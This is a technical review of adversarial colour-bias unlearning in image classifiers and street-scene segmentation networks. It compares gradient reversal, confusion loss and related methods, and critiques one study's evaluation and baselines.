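Before Kim and colleagues, Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, had already removed named attributes from features, and had decided against gradient reversal. They worked on faces. In the photographs of film actors that they used, the women tend to be younger than the men, so a network trained to estimate age also learned to use gender. They objected that reversal penalises correct classifications, when the goal is a classifier that has no idea either way. Their confusion loss compares the bias head's prediction with a uniform distribution over the n possible values:

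L_conf = −(1/n) · Σ_k ln p_k

where p_k is the probability that the head gives to value k. In each round, they first trained the bias head as far as it would go, and then adjusted the features to lower the task loss plus 0.1 times the confusion loss.

The table illustrates the difference for a case with two possible colours. It gives the quantity that training lowers when it adjusts f under each approach.

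| Bias head's probability for the true colour | Reversed colour loss | Confusion loss | Kim and colleagues' λ term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | 1.20 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 10% | −2.30 | 1.20 | −0.33 |

Reversal favours features that make the head h confidently wrong. But with two colours, a head that is always wrong reveals the colour just as well as one that is always right. In practice, further training would soon correct h, and f would have to change again, which is one reason such training can cycle instead of converging. The confusion loss and the λ term are instead both lowest when h gives each colour equal probability.

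The three methods differ in gradient strength. When the head assigns 99% probability to the true colour, the slope with respect to that colour's score is 0.49 for the confusion loss, 0.05 for the λ term and 0.01 for reversal. Reversal is therefore weakest when the features reveal colour most clearly. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that a different pair of losses could give stronger gradients early in training, but they saw no significant improvement when they tried one.

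Alvi and colleagues froze the convolutional layers in all their experiments because they found no significant benefit from training them, so only the later, fully connected layers unlearned anything. Street-scene segmentation networks consist almost entirely of convolutional layers, so the researchers' method can't be applied to these networks without changes.

### Coloured digits

Kim and colleagues planted biases in well-known datasets so that they could control what the networks had to unlearn. In MNIST, a set of grey handwritten digits, they gave each digit its own colour in the training images, such as crimson for 0 and teal for 1. The colours in the test images were random, so a network that had learned "teal means 1" would fail.

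Kim and colleagues drew each image's colour from a normal distribution around the digit's assigned colour. They varied the strength of the bias by changing the variance from 0.02 to 0.05, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. At the lowest variance, the standard deviation is about 36 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the colours stay close to the assigned ones. The paper's supplement confirms that the test colours were unbiased, with nearly the same average colour for all ten digits.

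At every level of bias, the network trained with unlearning did better than both the baseline and a network trained with the confusion loss. When the researchers coloured all the test digits alike, the baseline's mistakes depended on the colour. Similar colours led to similar mistakes, as with the teal of 1 and the greenish blue of 3. This pattern disappeared after unlearning.

Kim and colleagues also compared their method with training and testing in greyscale. The results were close, with unlearning slightly ahead in most cases. They take this as a sign that unlearning leads to more informative features, but greyscale doesn't remove all of the bias here. By the usual formula, the crimson assigned to 0 has a grey value of 84 and the lemon assigned to 2 has a value of 214, so a network can still tell the two digits apart by brightness.

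### Bright dogs and dark cats

For a test on real photographs, the researchers sorted 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats by hand into bright, dark and other animals. One training set had 10,047 pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had 6,738 of dark dogs and bright cats. They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on one set and tested it on the other, where the link between brightness and species was reversed. They also tested it on 12,500 pictures without a planted bias. Those pictures had no public labels, so they used the predictions of a network trained on all 25,000 as the correct answers.

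The table gives accuracy in per cent. They tested the greyscale network on greyscale images.

| | Trained on bright dogs, dark cats: reversed set | Same network: mixed pictures | Trained on dark dogs, bright cats: reversed set | Same network: mixed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 | 85.2 |
| Greyscale | 83.7 | 94.8 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 90.1 |
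| Confusion loss | 85.3 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 90.4 |
| Confusion loss and reversal | 89.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 92.9 |
| Kim and colleagues, without the reversal layer | 88.5 | 95.9 | 86.3 | 93.0 |
| Kim and colleagues, full method | 90.3 | 96.4 | 87.3 | 93.8 |

The full method cut the error on the first reversed set from 25.0% to 9.7%. Greyscale helped less. This was almost inevitable, because the planted bias was in brightness, which greyscale preserves. The test therefore gives unlearning an advantage over simply removing colour.

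Gradient reversal alone was no better than greyscale in one direction and 6 points better in the other. Most of the remaining gain came from combining it with a loss that aims at even odds. The choice of that loss made little difference, since the older confusion loss with reversal added came within about 1 point of the full method in every column. Kim and colleagues averaged their results over runs but don't report the spread, so it is hard to tell whether a gap that small is real.

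Their experiment on faces gave smaller gains. They trained networks to recognise gender on pictures of younger women and older men, with age as the attribute to unlearn, and then tested them on a reversed set of older women and younger men. Guessing would give 50%; the baseline scored 59.9%, and unlearning raised this to 68.0%. When they had the network learn age and unlearn gender instead, the confusion loss did slightly better on the reversed set than their own method (66.8% against 65.3%).

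Kim and colleagues suspect that unlearning helped less here because age and gender aren't fully independent in pictures of faces, whereas a digit has no natural colour. They conclude that one should understand a bias thoroughly before removing it. Street scenes resemble the faces more than the digits because some parts of a scene, such as the sky, have a limited range of colours, even though others, such as cars, can be any colour.

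### Fitting a bias head to a segmentation network

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei applied the method to DeepLabV3 and SegNet. It suits segmentation in one way, because the features form a grid and h can predict a colour for each position, just as g predicts a class.

They attached h directly after the ASPP module in DeepLabV3, where there are 1,280 stacked feature maps, and just before the last layer in SegNet, where there are 64. Both positions are much later in the network than in Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18, where the top two residual blocks belonged to g.

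A late fork lets almost every layer adapt, because it puts almost the whole network in f, and the reversed gradient reaches every layer before the fork and none after it. In SegNet, it also prevents the stored pooling positions from bypassing h on their way to the decoder, as they would if h were at the end of the encoder. The drawback is that features so close to the output mostly describe the class. If they identify a region as sky, they also indicate that it is probably bright, so removing the brightness information removes some of the class information too.

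The researchers first trained the network to segment without the bias head, h, then switched on h and its losses. This resembles Ganin and Lempitsky's gradual increase, but the change happened all at once. They trained for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training images) with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001, and used class weights in the loss.

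The paper leaves out several settings that one would need to repeat the experiment:

- the values of λ and μ
- the layers of the bias head
- the length of the initial phase without it
- the number of colour levels
- the batch size and the random seeds

Kim and colleagues' paper and supplement don't give values for λ and μ either. Anyone repeating the work would have to look for them in the public code repository named in a footnote in *Just Drive*.

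Some of these omissions affect how to interpret the results. In the worked example, the weight on colour fell when μ was 1 but didn't change when μ was 0.5. A bias head with too few layers might fail to predict colour that the features still contain, so the training would look successful without having removed much. DeepLabV3's feature maps at the fork are typically an eighth or a sixteenth of the image's height and width, so to match them, colour labels at a quarter of the image's size would need further shrinking, or the features would need enlarging. That choice determines how fine a colour pattern the network has to remove from its features.

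### Was it the first use in segmentation?

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei present their study as the first to apply this kind of unlearning to semantic segmentation. That claim is too broad, because researchers had used adversarial training against a second head on street scenes five years earlier.

Hoffman, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *FCNs in the Wild*, adapted a segmentation network from one set of street images to another without segmentation labels for the second set. They trained a domain classifier to tell which set each position in the last feature layer came from. They then adjusted the features to make the two sets indistinguishable, by lowering the average of the classifier's loss with the correct domain labels and its loss with the labels swapped. With two domains, this is the same as the confusion loss that Alvi and colleagues later used on faces. Hoffman, Wang and colleagues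 classified positions rather than whole images because the network makes a prediction at each position, and a single comparison per image would lose too much information.

Hoffman and colleagues tested the approach across cities, from synthetic to real streets, and between the seasons in SYNTHIA. The seasonal case comes close to unlearning colour, since a domain classifier could tell summer from winter largely by greenery and snow. But their method removes whatever distinguishes the two sets of images, and it needs unlabelled images from the new conditions. It also uses the typical size of each class in the labelled images to guide predictions on the new ones.

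Gradient reversal was also used in segmentation well before 2021. The supplement to *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) reports segmentation results from a network trained with it. The method trains two classifiers to disagree and the feature extractor to make them agree, with no bias head. The reversal layer let a single update replace three training steps at about the same accuracy.

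The closest precedent is a medical imaging paper, *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, March 2021), which trained networks to unlearn which scanner had produced a brain image. It applied the method to segmentation as well as age prediction, and extended it to other unwanted attributes. Like *Just Drive*, which came out nine months later, it aimed to remove a known nuisance from the features while the network kept doing its main task.

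None of these three studies trained a network to unlearn colour itself using labels computed from the image. They therefore don't contradict the claim if it is narrowed to the first use of colour unlearning in street-scene segmentation.

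## Did colour unlearning make street-scene segmentation more robust?

The evidence that colour unlearning helps on street scenes comes from one study, which found mostly small gains. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei trained DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes with and without the bias head. They compared the two networks on ordinary validation images, the three recoloured versions, and street scenes with artificial rain or fog. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

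| | Baseline | Unlearned | Difference in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 58.5 | 58.8 | +0.3 | +0.5% |
| greyscale | 36.2 | 37.5 | +1.3 | +3.6% |
| colour jitter | 33.3 | 34.1 | +0.8 | +2.4% |
| inverted | 8.5 | 13.7 | +5.2 | +61% |
| synthetic rain | 39.4 | 38.9 | −0.5 | −1.3% |
| synthetic fog | 52.8 | 54.0 | +1.2 | +2.3% |

The improvement of "up to 61%" in the paper's abstract is the inversion result, described there as the best observed case. The unlearned network gained 5.2 points to reach 13.7%, which is only slightly better than the 10.1% achieved by guessing from pixel position alone and too low to be useful in a car.

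Unlearning also produced a relative change of 61% in Kim, Kim and colleagues' test on dogs and cats, but that was a cut in error. If we define the driving network's error as 100% minus its mIoU, its error on inverted images fell from 91.5% to 86.3%, a relative cut of 6%.

The greyscale result is easier to interpret. A network that ignored hue and saturation would score the same on greyscale images as on the originals. The baseline lost 22.3 points in greyscale and the unlearned network lost 21.3, so unlearning removed about one point of the reliance on colour. Judging by Mütze and colleagues' greyscale network, most of the other 21 points could have been recovered.

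The drop under jitter shrank by even less, from 25.2 to 24.7 points. In rain it grew from 19.1 to 19.9.

In the method's favour, accuracy on ordinary images didn't drop. A drop was a real risk because the training works against information that partly identifies the class. But a network that had unlearned very little would also have kept its accuracy.

### Better on vehicles, worse on roads

Individual categories changed more than the averages. Segmentation of vehicles improved in all six conditions. Segmentation of humans improved in five, but under inversion the IoU for humans fell from 13.9% to 10.1%, a loss of 3.8 points, or 27%. The abstract's statement that the unlearned network is "consistently better" at both categories is therefore true only for vehicles.

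Segmentation of flat surfaces (road and sidewalk) got worse in every condition except inversion. The largest loss was in rain, where IoU fell 16.8 points, from 71.9% to 55.1%. Road and sidewalk cover 43% of the pixels in the Cityscapes training images. If they cover a similar share of the rain images, and the network's mistakes were all missed road or sidewalk, then it mislabelled an extra 7% of the average image, which is several times the area covered by people.

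Yet the mIoU in rain fell by only half a point, because it weights every class equally. Two of the classes are flat surfaces and six are vehicles, so a network that gets better at vehicles and worse at roads can have about the same mIoU as before, or a higher one. The change in rain still looks like a change for the worse for a car, which has to know where it can drive.

It isn't clear which classes the network assigned to the road pixels it missed. It can have labelled few of them as human, because the human category's score rose in rain. People cover just over 1% of the training images, so mislabelling even a small share of the road as human would have lowered that score. A count of confusions between classes, which Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei leave to future work, would answer the question.

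### Do rigid shapes explain the pattern?

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei suggest that objects with rigid shapes benefit from unlearning. Cars have similar outlines, so a network that can't rely on colour can rely on shape instead. The results on inverted images offer some support, because inversion changes the colours but preserves outlines. On these images, unlearning improved the segmentation of vehicles but worsened that of humans, whose outlines change as they move.

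The other five conditions fit this explanation less well. Segmentation of humans improved in all five, even though human outlines vary as much in fog as in a negative image. Zhang and Mazurowski's experiments with polygons also suggest that a network benefits less from shape when outlines vary, which should have limited the improvement for humans in every condition.

Another explanation does not involve shape. Cars and clothes come in many colours, so a network loses little by unlearning their colours and may make fewer mistakes. Asphalt is nearly always grey, so unlearning its colour removes useful evidence. This explanation predicts gains for vehicles and humans and losses for flat surfaces, which is what happened in most conditions. It doesn't fit the inversion results well, but so few labels are correct under inversion that a category's score may depend mainly on which wrong label the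 network tends to predict.

Traffic signs could help separate the two explanations because they have rigid shapes and standard colours. Segmentation of signs should improve if shape is what matters and get worse if variety of colour is what matters. The category scores can't settle this because they combine signs with poles and traffic lights.

A third possibility is that a network that can no longer use the grey of asphalt relies on its fine texture instead of the layout of the street. Rain streaks would obscure that texture, which would explain the size of the loss in rain, but no experiment has tested this. A suitable test would be to run an unlearned network on the smoothed and shuffled images that Heinert and colleagues later used on trained networks. Until then, the category scores are the only evidence that unlearning moved the network towards shape.

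### A weaker result on SYNTHIA

The method had a weaker effect on SYNTHIA. Recolouring did less harm to networks trained on that dataset, so unlearning plausibly had less to correct. If so, unlearning would be most useful for datasets with uniform lighting.

However, Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei report the SYNTHIA results only as training loss curves, without mIoU. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better labels. Suppose a network gives a pixel's correct class a probability of 1% and a wrong class 99%. The loss for that pixel is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If the probabilities change to 30% and 60%, the loss falls to 1.2, but the label is still wrong. Unlearning may well make a network less confident on strange images, because it removes information, and lower confidence alone could reduce the loss. The curves therefore don't show how many pixels changed label.

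### How the rain and fog images were made

The rain and fog tests seem closer to driving than inverted colours do. They start from ordinary Cityscapes photographs, and software adds the weather. Cityscapes comes with estimates of how far away each pixel is, so the software can make distant things fade more than near ones. In the usual fog model, a pixel with the value x at a distance of d metres becomes

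x′ = t·x + (1 − t)·L,  with t = e^(−βd)

where L is the colour of the fog, t is the share of light that gets through, and β sets the density. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), the source of the fog set, normally uses β = 0.01, which corresponds to a visibility of about 300 metres. With that density and a light grey fog of (220, 220, 220), the dark green leaf of the earlier examples, (40, 70, 30), becomes (57, 84, 48) at 10 metres and (154, 165, 150) at 100 metres.

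Fog is therefore partly a test of reliance on colour, because it pulls every hue towards grey and lightens dark objects. But it also weakens texture and edges, and it changes colours mostly in the distance. Grey asphalt 10 metres in front of the car hardly changes, going from RGB (110, 110, 110) to (120, 120, 120).

For the rain set, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-attentional Features for Single-image Rain Removal*, added two layers to each photograph. The image they produced is

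O = I·(1 − R − A) + R + L·A

where I is the dry photograph, R the layer of streaks and A the layer of fog, with all values between 0 and 1. R is strongest near the camera and fades with distance, while A grows with distance. Much of the road lies close to the camera, where the streaks are strongest, which may be why the baseline's score on flat surfaces was 21.7 points lower in rain than on clear images but did not drop in fog.

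Colour unlearning has no obvious way to help with rain streaks, which are thin, bright lines that add false texture and edges and hide whatever is behind them. So the small loss in rain doesn't contradict the idea behind unlearning, but it does show that a network trained to handle one kind of change won't necessarily handle another.

Both sets are synthetic, though carefully made. When Hu and colleagues asked people to rate how real various rain images looked, from 1 to 10, actual photographs averaged 8.9, their own images 6.4, and three earlier synthetic sets between 1.5 and 3.7. They acknowledge that the look of real rain and fog depends on how hard it is raining and on camera settings such as exposure time. Their formula also leaves the street dry, without puddles or reflections. Some evidence suggests that the synthetic fog resembles real fog. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with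 Synthetic Data*, a network trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 34.9% on 101 photographs of real fog, and further training on 498 of the synthetic images raised this to 37.8%.

### Old streets in new weather

The more serious problem is that the test scenes seem to come mostly from the Cityscapes training set. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei tested on 295 rain images and 550 fog images. Those numbers match the total number of scenes in each dataset, and most of the scenes in both datasets come from that training set.

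| | From the training split | From the validation split | Total | Share from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain scenes | 262 | 33 | 295 | 89% |
| fog scenes | 498 | 52 | 550 | 91% |

(The full rain dataset is larger, because it has 36 versions of every scene with different streaks and densities. A set of 295 images would be one version of each.)

Unless the researchers held these scenes back from training, about nine in ten of the test images show scenes that both networks were trained on in clear weather, with the same correct labels. Both datasets separate training scenes from test scenes. Hu and colleagues used the 33 validation scenes for testing, and the fog paper reserved its 52 for evaluation.

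The fog scores are slight evidence that the networks did benefit from being tested on familiar streets. The baseline's IoU on flat surfaces was higher in fog (94.3%) than on clear validation images (93.6%), even though adding fog to a photograph shouldn't make the road easier to find.

Reused streets could explain the 0.7 points, but so could overcast light. Both datasets contain only overcast scenes, because fog added to a sunny street with sharp shadows looks wrong. Roads without hard shadows are probably easier to label, and light fog hardly changes the foreground. Cordts and colleagues likewise suspected that softer light explained the better scores on their autumn images.

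Reuse would make the weather look less harmful than it is. Suppose a network scores 70% on clear images of its training streets and 58.5% on clear images of new ones, and that fog costs it 10 points on both. A fog set with nine tenths training scenes would give a score of roughly

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 48.5 = 58.9%

and fog would seem to do no harm at all. The baseline's real drop in fog, from 58.5% to 52.8%, may be an underestimate for the same reason. Scoring the same 550 scenes without the fog would show how much of the change is due to the weather.

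The comparison between the two networks is less affected, since both had seen the same streets. But it measures how well they recognise those streets when the view is obscured, and the network that does better there may not do better on a new street. Testing only on the validation scenes would fix this but leave just 33 images, in which some of the rarer classes, such as trains, might hardly appear.

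### One run of each network

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei don't report repeated runs or error bars. Two networks trained in exactly the same way still differ a little, because the random starting weights of new layers and the order of the images differ. In Mütze and colleagues' experiments, scores on ordinary images varied by about half a point from run to run. If that half point is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

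√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7 points

and about one pair of identical set-ups in twenty would differ by more than 1.4 points. Five of the six differences in mIoU are smaller than that. Only the gain under inversion is clearly larger, and the half point may be the wrong yardstick there. Training keeps networks close together on the images it uses, but nothing holds them together on negatives, so their scores on negatives could vary much more.

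The agreement between conditions is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six comparisons involve the same two networks. Five gains out of six would be fairly good evidence if each comparison used a different pair. If the unlearned network happened to be slightly better at vehicles for reasons unconnected with colour, it would probably be better at them in greyscale, jitter and fog as well.

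The choice of epoch is another possible source of error. The paper lists the minimum loss that each network reached on each set of images, so the researchers followed the loss on the altered images during training. If they also took the mIoU from the best epoch for each set, they used the test images to choose the network, which can inflate the score. If scores varied independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 100 epochs would be about 5 points above the average. Neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the network whose scores varied more. That could easily be the unlearned one, since its two heads pull the features in opposite directions. Choosing the epoch on ordinary validation images and testing that version once on the altered ones would avoid the problem.

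The baseline was also rather weak. Chen and colleagues reported 77.2% for DeepLabV3 on the Cityscapes validation images, 19 points more than the baseline in *Just Drive*. The extra twentieth class, void, can't explain the gap, because even an IoU of zero for void would lower Chen and colleagues' average only to 73.3%. Mütze and colleagues reached 65.2% even with a small encoder and no pretraining. Smaller images, a less suitable learning rate or a shorter training schedule could explain the low baseline. A one-point gain on a network with that much room for improvement may not carry over to one that is already well trained.

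### The missing comparison with colour jitter

Even if the gains are real, the experiment can't show that unlearning produced them or was the best way to get them. An obvious alternative is to train the ordinary network on images with randomly changed colours, known as colour jitter. Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei used colour jitter to test their networks but didn't train a comparison network with it. Jitter takes a few lines of code and needs no second head, so a more complicated method should have to outperform it.

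*Colour Augmentation for Improved Semi-supervised Semantic Segmentation* applies a similar idea to training in which only some of the images have labels. It attributes part of the difficulty of such training to the same kind of colour shortcut. To counter the shortcut, it varies the colours of the training images, which improved segmentation of everyday photographs.

Testing on greyscale, inverted and foggy images would be fairer and more informative than testing on jittered images, which favours a network trained on them. An ordinary network that continued training for as long as the unlearned one would be a useful second control. Switching on the bias head partway through training changes the loss, which can help or harm a network for reasons unrelated to colour. A bias head trained to predict random colour labels would reveal such side effects, because it would disturb the training without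 giving the network anything to unlearn.

### No replication, but several relatives

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei presented the study at an IEEE conference on big data in December 2021. Five years later, there appears to be no published replication and no direct follow-up applying this kind of colour unlearning to street-scene segmentation, so it is still unclear whether a second run would reproduce the 5.2 points.

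Related research hasn't filled the gap. In their 2025 discussion of earlier work on shape and texture bias in segmentation, Heinert and colleagues call the subject underexplored and describe only one explicit attempt at debiasing. That attempt used a different method, which trains on images with conflicting shape and texture and supplies labels for both. They note that its test on semantic segmentation was only a proof of concept.

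Most later researchers with similar aims have changed the images and left the features alone. The closest in spirit is *Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022), which also sets up a contest during training. It describes the style of an image by the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel, six numbers in all. Each training step has two parts:

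1. The method separates these six numbers from the rest of the image and changes them in whichever direction raises the segmentation loss. If a redder street would confuse the network most, the street becomes redder.
2. It recombines the image with its new style and trains the network on both the original and the altered version.

The network trains against a difficult image instead of a second head, so the method needs neither a capable bias head nor colour labels. But it covers only changes that those six numbers can express, such as a tint or a loss of contrast over the whole image. It can't reproduce autumn, which turns trees brown but leaves the road unchanged.

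*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* goes further and repaints the Cityscapes training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, either as a whole or one Voronoi cell at a time. The cell-by-cell version gives different parts of the same street different styles, so the change is more than a single tint across the image. Stillger and colleagues used cell-by-cell restyling in their work on infrared street scenes from Seoul. Compared with training on unaltered game images, it generally improved the networks' use of shape while preserving a moderate ability to use texture. Both studies are mainly about texture, and repainting also changes colour, so neither shows what unlearning colour alone would do.

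Other methods do act inside the network. *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information* (2025) describes *RobustNet* as identifying the features that change with an image's colours and lighting, and selectively removing them. Its aim is much like that of unlearning, but it has no bias head that must keep adapting to the network's features.

The 2025 paper itself takes a more cautious approach, weakening colour without removing it. Its method multiplies an image's low-frequency components by a number between 0 and 1. These components are the broad, gradual variations that carry most of the image's overall colour and shading. Deleting them would remove much of what differs between a video game and a real street, but also colour information that the network needs for its predictions.

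## Does unlearning remove colour from the features, and should it?

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei judged their unlearned network mainly by its segmentation scores, which don't measure how much colour information its features still held. Their only direct check was the bias head's loss during training. A high loss means the head fails to predict colour, either because the information is gone or because the head can't extract it.

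### What a failing bias head proves

Take a colour label with eight equally common levels. A head that knows nothing can do no better than give each level a probability of 1/8, which makes its loss ln 8, or about 2.08. (If some levels are more common than others, this benchmark is lower, because the head can favour the common ones.)

A loss far above 2.08 means the head does worse than chance. At a loss of 4.6, it gives the true level a probability of about 1%, so it is confidently wrong. The loss is the sum of H(B | F), which is the uncertainty about colour that remains given the features, and the mismatch between the head's predictions and the best possible ones. The uncertainty can't exceed 2.08, so the mismatch accounts for at least 2.5 of a loss of 4.6. The uncertainty could even be zero, because features that lead the head to predict bright for dark and dark for bright still distinguish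 the two.

Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei welcome a diverging loss in the bias head as a possible sign that colour information is leaving the features. In Kim and colleagues' account, however, the head ends up doing badly because the features no longer hold enough information, not because the head itself has diverged. The loss should then settle near the benchmark, and the λ term in their objective pulls it towards that value. A loss that keeps climbing suggests that the features are changing faster than the head can adapt.

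Even a loss that settles at 2.08 isn't proof, because a larger or better-trained head might still find the colour.

### Training a fresh classifier

A stricter test is to freeze the features after unlearning and train a new classifier, or probe, to recover the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their network predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative. A second head, behind a gradient reversal layer, predicted whether the author wrote African-American or Standard American English, used as a stand-in for race. Both labels were split evenly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

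After 50 epochs the second head's accuracy was 49.0%, about the level of guessing, but a fresh classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. Without unlearning, a fresh classifier reached 64.5% on those tweets, so unlearning had removed a little over half of the advantage over guessing. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, a fresh classifier reached 59.7% after unlearning.

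Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the second head. Using five such heads at once lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. A much stronger reversal also left accuracy on the main task at chance.

They repeated the experiment with race and sentiment correlated in the training data, which is closer to street scenes, where colour and class are related. The fresh classifier then reached 73.5% without unlearning and 60.6% with it. Enlarging the second head made the leak worse, and using five heads together lowered the classifier's score only to 58.6%.

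Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, warn against reading too much into such probes. They prove, for linear classifiers, that a probe may use main-task features that only correlate with the unwanted attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. In a street-scene network, a colour probe can predict green from features that indicate vegetation, without any trace of the pixel's actual colour.

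The same weakness affects the training. The second head can fail to distinguish clean features from features that still contain the attribute. Training may then favour the contaminated features because they separate the main classes by a wider margin. In one of their experiments, a text classifier that had not relied on the unwanted attribute began to rely on it after adversarial training. The proof assumes a frozen encoder with a linear layer on top, so it doesn't strictly apply to *Just Drive*, where nearly every layer could adapt.

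Kumar and colleagues also object that a network may hold information without using it, and that Elazar and Goldberg's test counts this as a failure. They propose to measure use instead:

spuriousness = | 1 − A / A* |

A is the network's accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation, and A* is a clean network's accuracy on the same examples. If the network labels 60% of brown-tree pixels correctly, and a network that never relied on colour gets 80% right, the score is 0.25.

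Recoloured validation images also measure how much a network uses colour. The unlearned network in *Just Drive* still lost 21.3 points in greyscale. A change of colour can only affect the output by changing the features, so the features clearly still held a good deal of colour information. A probe could show how much remained.

### Measuring the information another way

Later methods replace the bias head with a better measure of what the features contain. Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, estimate the mutual information between features F and colour C with a small network T:

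I(C; F) ≥ max over T of ( E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T] )

T scores pairs of features and colour, which come from the same image in true pairs and from different images in shuffled pairs. If the features contain no information about colour, true and shuffled pairs are statistically identical, and the highest value the estimate can reach is zero. If instead there are two equally common colours and the features determine the colour exactly, T can give matching pairs a score of ln 2 and mismatched pairs a hugely negative score. The first term, the average score of true pairs, is then ln 2. Half the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the average of e^T over them is ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1, and its logarithm is zero. The estimate is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the correct value.

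Ragonesi and colleagues argue that this estimator can be trained to convergence before each update to the features, whereas a perfectly trained bias head would leave almost no gradient to learn from. In their digit experiment, they updated the estimator 80 times for every update to the features. The method is still adversarial in form, because the features are trained to lower the same quantity that the estimator is trained to raise.

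It also describes how to set the unlearning strength, λ, without unbiased validation images, by choosing the largest value at which the network still fits its training data and the estimated information falls.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* that comparing an image's features only with its own colour label is not enough. Removing the link between a red zero and its own red may leave a link to the pinks and dark reds of other digits. Their method extracts a separate set of colour features, then trains the network to make each image's digit features unrelated to the colour features of other, similarly coloured images as well as to its own colour.

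The table shows each method's percentage accuracy at classifying Kim and colleagues' coloured digits and at recognising gender in their reversed set of faces.

| Method | Digits, strongest bias | Digits, weakest bias | Faces, reversed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 47.6 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| confusion loss | 67.6 | 91.7 | 63.7 |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.8 | 95.5 | 68.0 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues | 86.4 | 98.2 | 68.4 |
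| Zhu and colleagues | 94.3 | 98.5 | 70.4 |

Results on the digits have clearly improved, especially when the bias is strong. Part of the improvement may come from other changes, since the studies didn't all use the same networks. Zhu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within their own study. Their method scored 89.6% at the strongest bias without the pairs from different images or the added information about each image's neighbours. The later methods gained much less on faces. Ragonesi and colleagues did slightly worse than Kim and colleagues when they swapped the two sets of faces (63.1% against 64.2%), although they trained on only 2,000 images.

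Neither method would be easy to apply to street scenes. Ragonesi and colleagues found that their estimator needs large batches and works better with few features, and that training becomes less stable as λ rises. They shrank the features for faces to 128 numbers per image, while DeepLabV3 has 1,280 at every position of its feature map. Zhu and colleagues compare images in pairs, and the number of pairs would grow with the square of the number of positions. The formula for T also gives only a lower bound, so an estimate near zero may mean that T is too weak to find the colour, as with a bias head.

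### Erasing colour with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) avoids the contest altogether. It starts from a theorem: no linear classifier can predict an attribute from a set of features better than a constant guess if, and only if, the features have the same average for every value of the attribute. The method makes those averages equal while changing the features as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x])

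W rescales the features so that they all vary equally and independently, P picks out the directions linked to the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the features removes those directions. The formula requires only averages and covariances, with no training. For three colour channels with eight levels each, it would remove at most 21 of DeepLabV3's 1,280 directions.

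The paper tested the method on short biographies. The language model BERT turned each biography into a vector, and a linear classifier used the vector to predict the person's profession. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often their profession was predicted correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. This is possible because the method makes the average vectors for women and men equal over all biographies, but not within each profession.

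The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. Suppose that, after erasure, a feature is always 0 for dark pixels and is −1 or +1 equally often for bright ones. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the feature, but squaring it gives 0 for every dark pixel and 1 for every bright one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found that small neural networks could still detect attributes after *LEACE* had erased them from image features. The features came from four pretrained vision networks applied to photographs of faces, and the attributes came from a standard list of 40. They scored attackers, the models used to detect an erased attribute, by AUROC. This is the chance that the attacker ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On new images, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55, while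 small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90.

In a segmentation network, the layers after the erasure may be nonlinear too, and could recover the colour in the same way. If the only later layer is a final one of 1 by 1 filters, its class scores are linear in the features and the guarantee applies. But the average score for "sky" must then be the same over bright pixels as over dark ones, which is undesirable.

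### A digit can have any colour, but the sky can't

Coloured digits are a special case because their colour is unrelated to the class, so a network loses nothing useful by unlearning it. Kim and colleagues gained less from unlearning on faces, where age and gender were related, and Ragonesi and colleagues explain their own face results similarly.

In street scenes, colour helps identify surfaces such as sky and vegetation. Cityscapes puts all traffic lights in one class whatever colour they show, so a network doesn't need to distinguish red from green to label them. But a glowing lamp may still be the best evidence for a distant traffic light only a few pixels wide, and a driving system that uses the same features to read the signal needs its colour.

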